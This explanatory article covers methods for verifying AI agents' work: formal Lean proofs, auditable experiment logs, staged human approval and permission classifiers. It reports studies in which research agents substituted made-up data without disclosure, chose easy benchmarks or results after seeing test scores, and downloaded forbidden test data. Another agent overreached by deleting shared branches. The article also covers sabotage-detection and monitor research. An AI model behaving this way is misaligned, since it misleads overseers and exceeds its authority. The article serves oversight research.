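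Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write it in Lean makes *a*, *b* and *c* natural numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The resulting statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

People would notice this mistake quickly, since nobody could prove the statement. The dangerous errors are the ones that make a statement too weak. If the author excluded zero but accidentally limited *n* to 4, the statement would be true and much easier to prove. Fermat himself proved that case in the seventeenth century. The kernel would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it covered the whole theorem.

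An expert can usually compare a Lean statement with the original quite easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena cites a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib provides. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the algebra of symmetry. The meaning of the statement it proved depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena reports never having met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but weaker evidence that it captures the full theorem.

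According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers can also give Axiom's system a problem in ordinary language, and the model translates it into a Lean statement and then writes the proof, which a separate program checks. That program can't check whether the model translated the problem correctly.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model with results on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the release included Lean versions of many of the proofs and that more would follow. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers have some Lean code. The Lean versions could save a lot of reading for mathematicians facing hundreds of new papers at once.

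The Lean code doesn't always cover the main result. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 results with code (13%), the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. Xena considers that impressive in itself, but someone who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

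Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena wrote that people still had not checked this for many of the papers, but that there was no reason to expect failures. Comparing a few hundred statements with the originals takes experts a lot of work, but far less than reading all the proofs.

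OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. This is only weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such errors, because all three papers failed from the same error, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a random error would more likely than not have landed in that group. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that a wrong sign in the middle of an argument normally makes the next step fail the kernel's check.

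### Verified software

Proofs can do the same for software if someone can say precisely what the program should do. This is unusually easy for a proof checker, which should never accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers had an urgent reason to want this guarantee in 2026, because AI models had become good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although he had not seen an agent try this without being told to.

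Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a new checker called con-leche and proved that it is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

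The guarantee has limits. The consistency proof is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent and relies on the official Lean kernel to check it. A bug in the compiler used for con-leche could also cause a wrong answer. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug, so a proof that passes both versions is safer than one that passes only one.

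Few programs have a purpose that is easy to state formally. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site written entirely in Lean and based on a standard example that developers use to compare tools. Leangineering proved a few properties of the site, but no formal statement covers everything a blogging site should do. Leangineering instead counts the site as a correct implementation if it passes the example's official tests, which send it requests and click through its pages in a browser.

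## Keeping experiment logs that an auditor can follow

Reviewers need to know how an agent arrived at an experimental result, whereas a proof checker can confirm a theorem regardless of how the author found the proof. When an agent reports that its new method answers 74% of test questions correctly, the meaning of that number depends on what else the agent tried, and a finished paper usually leaves this out.

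Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a method on the same 500 test questions, and every version has a true accuracy of 70%. Luck alone typically moves each score by about two percentage points, since √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 74%. The agent can write up only that version, report its method and score accurately, and still produce a paper that looks the same as one about a method with a true accuracy of 74%.

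Two other problems are just as hard to see. Researchers keep test questions out of the training data, because a model that has seen them may simply remember the answers. If an agent trains a model on test questions by mistake, the paper will show a high score and still say that the questions were kept out. An agent may also try a method on six datasets, fail on five and report only the sixth. Failures make up much of what agents do. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) analyzed 24,008 agent runs on a set of AI research tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent.

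Evidence of these problems is in the trace, the record of what the agent did, including its commands, code, outputs, failed attempts and decisions. Two studies have measured how much seeing the trace helps an auditor.

### Four pitfalls in automated research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls. Both systems take a research task, run experiments and write a paper. The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", accepts or rejects a row of colored shapes, and the system has to develop a method that predicts whether a row will be accepted.

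**Choosing easy benchmarks.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets to test its method on. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly among the five difficulty levels until it was given the best previous score on each dataset. The easiest level then rose from 18.0% to 47.1% of its choices.

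To test whether AI research systems leak test data, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so a method that didn't use the test labels could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory peeked at the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs, because it sometimes replaced the supplied data with a small sample or made-up data. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and neither paper disclosed them.

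**Misusing metrics.** The systems could report either or both of two equally valid accuracy measures, and they showed no sign of picking whichever made their results look better. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes substituted measures that nobody had asked for.

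**Selecting results after the fact.** Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both score their own candidate experiments to decide which to take further. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Test scores are not supposed to affect the choice, but Agent Laboratory chose that candidate in only 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5% before the reversal. The AI Scientist v2 chose it in 31.5%, down from 82.0%, and chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49.0%, up from zero.

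Newer agents may avoid some of these mistakes. But any agent that sees test scores while it decides what to write up can make the last one, which inflates results in the same way as the 20 versions above.

### Auditing with and without the trace

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could spot the pitfalls. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions on what to look for, and no human auditors took part. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. Where the systems rarely or never produced a pitfall, the researchers planted it by hand. For data leakage, they edited the code so that the training data included the test data, and changed the logs to match. The auditor judged each project from the paper alone, and also from the paper, logs and code together.

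| Pitfall | Paper alone: flaws caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: flaws caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the logs and code raised this to 74.0%. Accuracy improved most for leaked test data, which is often easy to see in the code that splits the data but almost impossible to detect from prose.

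A false alarm rate of 30% is still high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects are flawed. With only the papers, this auditor would flag about 446 projects, of which only 11% would be flawed, about the same as if it had picked at random. With the logs and code, it would flag about 348, of which 22% would be flawed. That helps a person decide where to look first, but they would still have to clear 270 sound projects.

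The auditor also had advantages that real auditors may lack. It knew which pitfall to look for, and a planted flaw may leave clearer evidence than an accidental one. The rates don't show how much of the improvement came from the logs and how much from the code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both for AI-generated research.

### How the layout of a trace affects an audit

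*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) compares traces from three systems that each worked on the same astronomy problem, classifying stars whose brightness varies, and wrote a report. The researchers built one of the systems, also called DiscoveryAgent, so they had a stake in the result. The other two were Kosmos, an AI scientist from Edison Scientific, and a general coding agent that the researchers repeatedly prompted to continue.

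The three traces took different forms:

- DiscoveryAgent breaks its research into rounds and each round into queries. It saves a checkpoint for every query, with a readable summary, and labels each version of the code with the matching round and query.
- Kosmos produced 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and outputs.
- The coding agent left a single folder in which logs, code, data and figures had piled up without any set structure.

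Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, for example by raising a number or deleting a caveat. They did this five times with different selections of claims. The auditors, again language models (three versions of GPT-5.6), labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

Queen and colleagues scored the audits with F1, which combines the share of altered claims the auditor caught with the share of its flags that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. The strongest auditor scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's trace and lower on the other two. Weaker auditors did almost as well on DiscoveryAgent's trace but fell further behind on the others. Without a trace, the strongest auditor scored 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's report, 0.135 on Kosmos's and 0.315 on the coding agent's. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67,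 so the strongest auditor must have missed most of the altered claims when it had no trace.

Some of the misses show what makes a trace hard to use. One altered claim about the Kosmos data gave the coverage in one of the telescope's color bands as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only 3 of 6 auditors caught this, because the dataset summary only pointed to another output that had the true value. Another altered claim gave the rate at which the model confused two rare types of star as 34% instead of 43%, and 5 of 9 auditors noticed. The correct figure was in a notebook's output but not in the main results table.

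The coding agent's report originally warned that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors did not notice that this warning was later deleted. The evidence was spread over several experiments, and no single record connected them.

The comparison covers only one research problem, and Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints for auditors of this kind. DiscoveryAgent's advantage did remain after they adjusted for how hard the altered claims in each report were to spot. The test also measures only whether a report matches its trace, so a report that matches perfectly can still be wrong about the stars.

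They also ran a small study with people. Eight machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in a paper that contained 36 planted ones. Four had the paper and code but could not use AI tools, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the checkpoints and an AI auditor they could question, and found an average of 3.50 each. Because the second group had both the checkpoints and AI help, the study can't separate their effects, and even that group missed about nine errors in ten. Deliberate corruption may be especially hard to find. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors with full research logs did little better than chance at spotting it.

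In a project on proteins, an auditing agent discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data despite instructions not to, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restarted from DiscoveryAgent's checkpoint at the end of round five with tighter restrictions, so they kept the earlier work.

### What a usable log contains

Each of these failures suggests something that a log should keep.

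| The log keeps | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Every run, including failed and abandoned ones | Is the reported result the best of many? |
| The exact code for each run | Does the code do what the paper describes? |
| The exact data, and how the agent divided it | Did test examples get into the training data? Did the agent substitute other data? |
| Random seeds, settings and software versions | Does the run give the same result again? |
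| Raw outputs | Does the reported number follow from them? |
| The times at which the agent saw test scores | Could the scores have influenced which result it chose? |
| A link from each claim to the runs behind it | Which of these records matter for this claim? |

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of an experiment, such as the order in which a model sees its training examples.

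Experiment trackers such as MLflow can already record much of this, including each run's settings, results, code version and software environment. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that agents rarely check their reports against these records on their own. Trackers also don't normally store the links in the table's last row, according to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026). An auditor may therefore have complete records of 200 runs but be unable to tell which run produced the number in the abstract.

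Without those links, a report can also become outdated as the agent revises its code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, call this kind of mismatch "claim drift". Their system is designed to prevent it, but they still found it in 3.6% to 16.7% of the cases they audited, depending on the task and the kind of evidence.

Liu and colleagues propose a standard format with separate folders for claims and reasoning, code, the history of what the agent tried, and raw results. An entry for a dead end includes the original idea, how it failed and what the researchers learned. The format also records whether an idea came from a person or an AI, and an AI's suggestion keeps that label until a researcher confirms it. Because the results have their own folder, a second agent can receive the code and the claim without the expected numbers, so it can't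 copy them.

An agent writes most of this record at the end of each working session, using the conversation and outputs from that session. This saves researchers work, but the history is then partly the agent's own summary, and agents sometimes make false statements in summaries (covered in a later section). The raw outputs are therefore the safest part of the log to rely on.

### Following one claim through a log

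*From Prose to Properties* describes the entry for a claim in Liu and colleagues' format. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) lists fields for the statement, the conditions under which it applies, what would disprove it, its current status and the experiments that support it. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to improve a program that sorts customers' emails into complaints and other messages. The agent reports that its new program is three points more accurate than the old one, and the log contains this entry:

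| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The new program sorts 84.0% of emails correctly, and the old one 81.0% |
| Conditions | Emails in English from 2025 |
| What would disprove it | An average improvement of less than one point over five seeds |
| Status | Supported |
| Supporting runs | Run 17 (new program), run 2 (old program) |
| Code and data | The saved versions for each run, with 1,000 test emails |
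| Raw output | The predicted category of each test email |

The auditor first opens the output of run 17 and counts 840 correct predictions out of 1,000, which confirms the 84.0%. The auditor then confirms that no test email appears in the training data and that both runs used the same test emails. Everything checked so far supports the claim.

Next, the auditor looks for other runs of the same two programs. Each program ran with five seeds. The new program scored 80.9%, 81.6%, 80.7%, 84.0% and 81.3%, an average of 81.7%, while the old program averaged 81.3%. The average improvement is 0.4 points, or four emails in a thousand, so the claim fails its own test. The auditor changes the claim's status to "not supported".

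The auditor could do this only because the log kept the eight runs that the agent didn't mention. If it had kept only runs 2 and 17, every check would have supported the agent's claim. The "what would disprove it" field helped too, provided the agent filled it in before seeing the results. Otherwise, the agent could have chosen a test that it knew the claim would pass.

### Repeating a computation and confirming a finding

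If the auditor reruns run 17 with the same code, data and seed, the new program will probably score 84.0% again. A matching score shows that the agent didn't invent the number. To confirm the finding, the auditor needs a test that could give a different result, such as a run with new seeds, a run with emails from a later year, or a run of a second version of the program that someone else writes from the description.

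*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 projects from a single automated research system. It could not check 92 of them, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Of the other 96, only 33 reproduced their reported numbers, and in 8 of those 33 the code didn't match the report's claims. One report credited a drop in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to a particular technique, but the code used a different one. Rerunning that code would reproduce the number without revealing that the explanation was wrong.

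A failed rerun can be misleading too. Another project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but Shen and colleagues' auditing system got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so the system could run only the final stage. It marked the project as "blocked" because it couldn't determine whether the original score was right. Links can stop working, which is a good reason for a log to keep copies of data and models.

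Neither kind of rerun would catch every mistake. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to find related genes, and grouped them by the first letters of their names. It treated all genes starting with "CD" as a family, although many are unrelated. Rerunning the code would give the same answer every time. An audit after the run exposed the problem, but an auditor needs some knowledge of biology to see why the grouping makes no sense.

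In the same project, DiscoveryAgent found that one group of immune-cell genes was unusually rich in possible drug targets. Auditing agents tried to confirm this by redoing the analysis with an independent list of targets and allowing for the fact that researchers have studied some genes much more than others. Most of the pattern weakened, and only the link with small-molecule drugs held up.

### Searching logs that are too long to read

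A long project can produce millions of lines of logs and code, so auditors need automated help to search them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed current guidance. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contributed to it. The steps are to decide the purpose of the analysis, organize the logs in a database, explore them, choose a specific question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automated search for a pattern, from a keyword search to a language model with a set of criteria.

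They illustrate the steps with agents that did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity challenges. Reading some of the logs by hand, they found that the agents had refused to take key actions they considered too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because the agents phrased them in different ways. They then used a language model as the scanner. On 400 samples labeled by a researcher, it identified refusals almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognize, and scanners may do much worse on subtle problems.

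Dubois and colleagues advise people to read at least a sample of the logs. They suggest including successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. They also recommend checking some of the logs that the scanner did not flag, to learn what it misses. Because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the log, they should be required to cite the relevant lines. Anyone who switches to a different model should validate the scanner again.

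Much of this advice comes from informal experience. Dubois and colleagues say that researchers still don't know how large a validation sample should be, how quickly scanners become less reliable as logs get longer, or which ways of recording an agent's actions are easiest to analyze.

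## Asking for human approval at stages of the task

Logs help an auditor find mistakes after an agent has finished. With staged approval, the agent stops during the task to ask for a person's consent, so that person can reject a bad idea before the agent spends hours on it.

The agent usually asks for approval first when it presents a plan, before it starts the work. A plan takes much less time to read than the work it leads to. The search feature in GitHub's tutorial was 1,721 lines of code, but a list of its four layers fits on a few lines. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* reviews the plan before the agent "goes off and does a ton of work". Another finds code much less taxing to review after telling the agent exactly how to build it.

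Stopping for approval later in the task limits how far a mistake can spread. Suppose a task has ten stages of equal length, and the agent has a 5% chance of taking a wrong turn at each one. The chance of at least one wrong turn is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo everything from the first wrong turn onward, which wastes 2.4 stages of work on average. An extra check after stage five cuts the waste to 1.4 stages, because a mistake in the first half no longer carries into the second. Checking after every stage cuts it to 0.5, but the eight additional checks together save slightly less work than the one after stage five. These figures hold only if the person notices every wrong turn and the agent gets the redone stages right.

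### What the person sees and decides

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent can read files but can't change them. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses a separate planner that has no tools for writing files. Once the plan is ready, the person approves it or sends it back with comments. In Claude Code, the person also chooses how closely to supervise the work that follows, for example by reviewing each edit or by leaving most of the checking to an automated system. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns people not to approve a plan just because it is long or confidently written. It recommends objecting to specific weaknesses, such as a step that is too broad or a missing explanation of how the result will be verified.

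*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that developers saved in open-source projects. The files most often contained the steps, the parts of the code those steps affect, and the tests to run afterward. According to the study, a plan that lacks any of these probably doesn't give the agent enough guidance.

GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, both released in 2025, divide the planning into several documents. The first describes what the software should do, the second describes how to build it, and the third lists the tasks. The person can correct each document before the agent uses it to write the next one and, finally, the code. For the shop that lowers its free-delivery threshold, the first document might state that a basket of exactly $40 before tax qualifies. This settles two questions that a reviewer would otherwise have to ask about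 the finished code.

In some research systems, the person and the agent write the plan together. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype for agents that browse the web and run code. The person sees a list of steps in ordinary language, edits it directly or by sending a message, and presses "Accept" to start. During the work, the person can pause the agent or take over its browser. If the agent needs a new plan, it must ask for approval again.

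*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor for scientists in which each step of a plan belongs to either the person or the agent. The agent might search for papers, for example, and the researcher might then add some that it missed and decide which ones matter. The researcher can also run the first few steps, look at the results and rewrite the rest of the plan. In a lab study, 16 researchers could steer the agent better with this editor than with a chat tool, and found the two about equally easy to use.

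A permission prompt covers a single action. The person sees the agent's proposed command and can usually allow it once, allow it from then on, or refuse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show the command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script to run. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in the study.

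### Whether people correct bad plans

The largest experiment on plan approval gives little reason to rely on it. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could supervise each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws. The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5 before and after people had a chance to edit them. (Where the table shows a range, the two groups that could edit had different averages.)

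| Task | Agent's plan | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

On average, people's edits improved only the worst plan and made all three good ones worse. Among people who saw the flawed plans but could not edit them, only 3% to 21% said they distrusted the plans, depending on the task and group. The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly on its own and 56% when people took part in both planning and execution, which is not a significant difference.

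The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, and the flaws were partly specific to the experiment. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped the second. Participants had learned this rule in a short tutorial, while a programmer reviewing a plan for familiar code would know much more about what could go wrong.

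*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a plan mode on 24 spreadsheet users, who each did one task with it and one without. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a vacation from a table of destinations. The agent could ask questions before it proposed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps.

The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without the plan mode. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, but the group answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. With the plan mode, people sent fewer correction requests afterward (1.4 on average instead of 2.2), but the whole task took longer (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8). Most of the benefit seems to have come from the questions, which let people say what they wanted before the agent started. Participants preferred the plan mode overall. Kumar and colleagues work at Microsoft,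 which has since added the mode to Excel.

Developers seem more willing to challenge plans in their own work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. That is strong evidence that they don't approve plans automatically, but it doesn't show how many bad plans they catch. Some users will reject good plans because they have changed their minds about what they want.

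Mozannar and colleagues tried to measure how much an informed helper could improve an agent's results, using a language model in place of a person. The model had access to a human-written plan for each of 162 research questions. With its help, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But in 18% of tasks the agent gave no final answer and the helper supplied one, so a large part of the improvement may not have come from better plans.

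### When approval becomes a habit

Critics of staged approval argue that people who receive many requests stop reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they are short of time. Many users turn the prompts off, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Approval of this kind, where nobody looks at individual actions, was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

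Claude Code users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, put the approval rate at 93%, and the company's August figure was 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 2% of commands were harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 98%. The important measure is how many harmful commands people catch.

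Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the company running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

These figures warrant caution. The testers weren't working on their own code, and people with their own files at risk might read more carefully. Some of the decline could also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, if those who clicked quickly were more likely to get that far. And Anthropic published the results to promote an automated alternative. But even if careful developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would still approve nearly half.

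Experienced users tend to let an agent run without asking for approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, the news site The Decoder reports. The share was above 40% among people who had used it for at least 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

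Interrupting may be a better use of attention than approving every command, since the person steps in only after noticing a problem. But part of the rise in interruptions is probably because people who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. The figures also don't show whether experienced users stop more mistakes, and interrupting works only if someone is watching when the agent goes wrong.

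### Fewer stops and better ones

One way to keep people from approving out of habit is to ask them less often. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people deal with agents' errors. Most checked the result, read back through the history to find the mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo the steps that followed. The researchers then built a model that estimates how long this process will take and places checks where they minimize the expected total time.

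They then had 48 people supervise agents both with these spaced checks and with a single check at the end. The spaced checks reduced completion time by 13.54% on average, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This fits the ten-stage example, where the check at stage five saved the most work. But the experiment had no version with a check after every step, so it doesn't show how much people would gain if an agent that asks for approval after every step asked less often.

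Another reply is to ask only about risky actions. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action according to whether it is always, sometimes or never irreversible. The agent can scroll down a page freely but must ask before uploading a file. For actions that are sometimes irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. In a study with 12 people, participants wanted to approve payments, but half of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. (Teams can also sort finished changes by risk before merging them, which comes up in the case against designing for human reading.)

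Claude Code's auto mode takes this further by having a model make most of the approval decisions. The agent can read files and edit the project without asking, because version control lets people review those edits later. Riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

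In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the August test, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, far more than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Users can also set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the ten actions a model had picked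 out, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Saw actions picked by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

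The rules reduced prompts but also protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. The group that was asked to approve each action let through only 40%. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, although the study doesn't test this. Some people joined the rules group after random assignment ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized experiment.

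The second group got ten prompts instead of 18 but blocked no more of the unrequested actions, which also counts against the idea that people will read carefully if they get fewer prompts. But a session of 18 actions may be too short for anyone to get tired, so the study is weak evidence about developers who face hundreds of prompts. Also, not every approval was a mistake. The unrequested action people approved most often was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which some may have found helpful.

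Agents can also ask questions that need more than a yes. Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet agent might ask what period a budget should cover, and the person has to think, at least briefly, to answer. Permission prompts can also offer more choice. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system called ConLeash with 16 people. As Yan describes it, ConLeash reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs, so permission to delete files in one folder need not extend to another. A study this small can't establish whether such choices would keep users attentive for months.

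### Faults that arise in carrying out the plan

An agent can make mistakes in carrying out a correct plan that a person has approved. For example, if the plan is to make delivery free for baskets of $40 or more, the agent may write code that requires more than $40. Nobody could catch this mistake by reading the plan, because the mistake is only in the code.

A study by He and colleagues found that such failures were common. Of 717 runs that started from a plan with the top score, 235 (33%) still gave a wrong result. In almost half of these, the agent chose the right action but filled in a detail wrongly. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. For example, the plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent succeeded in 3% to 6% of runs of this task when nobody supervised the steps, and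 in 22% to 23% when someone did. Newer agents make fewer of these mistakes, but they take on longer tasks, which leave more room for error.

Agents can also do more than the person meant to approve. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code, and the agent tried to delete copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In most of the cases that Anthropic's classifier missed, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. People who approve a short plan also have difficulty telling what their approval covers, because the plan leaves out most of the actions it will lead to.

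Some systems return to the person when the work departs from the plan. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* can write a new plan if, for example, a failed test reveals a deeper problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that interfaces track what the user expects and flag departures from it, so that people approve changes to the terms of the task rather than each action. Both ideas depend on software noticing the departure, but an agent that misreads "$40 or more" has no sign that it has left the plan.

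The person therefore still has to check the result, and approving stages of the task along the way doesn't guarantee that they will check it well. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. People readily found mistakes that caused visible failures, but when the faulty code passed its checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

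## Training models to produce work that can be checked

In the methods described so far, an agent supplies something along with its work, such as a test, a log or a plan. Even with all of these, a reviewer can struggle to follow the agent's reasoning. Some researchers therefore want developers to train models to write answers that people or weaker models can check.

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, nothing in the training keeps the reasoning readable.

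Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each question in several different ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where a reviewer is most useful.

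The solutions had become less legible, meaning that their answers were harder for a person or weaker model to check from the reasoning given. Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve legibility with a game between models, which they adapted from a design that Anil and colleagues published in 2021.

### The prover-verifier game

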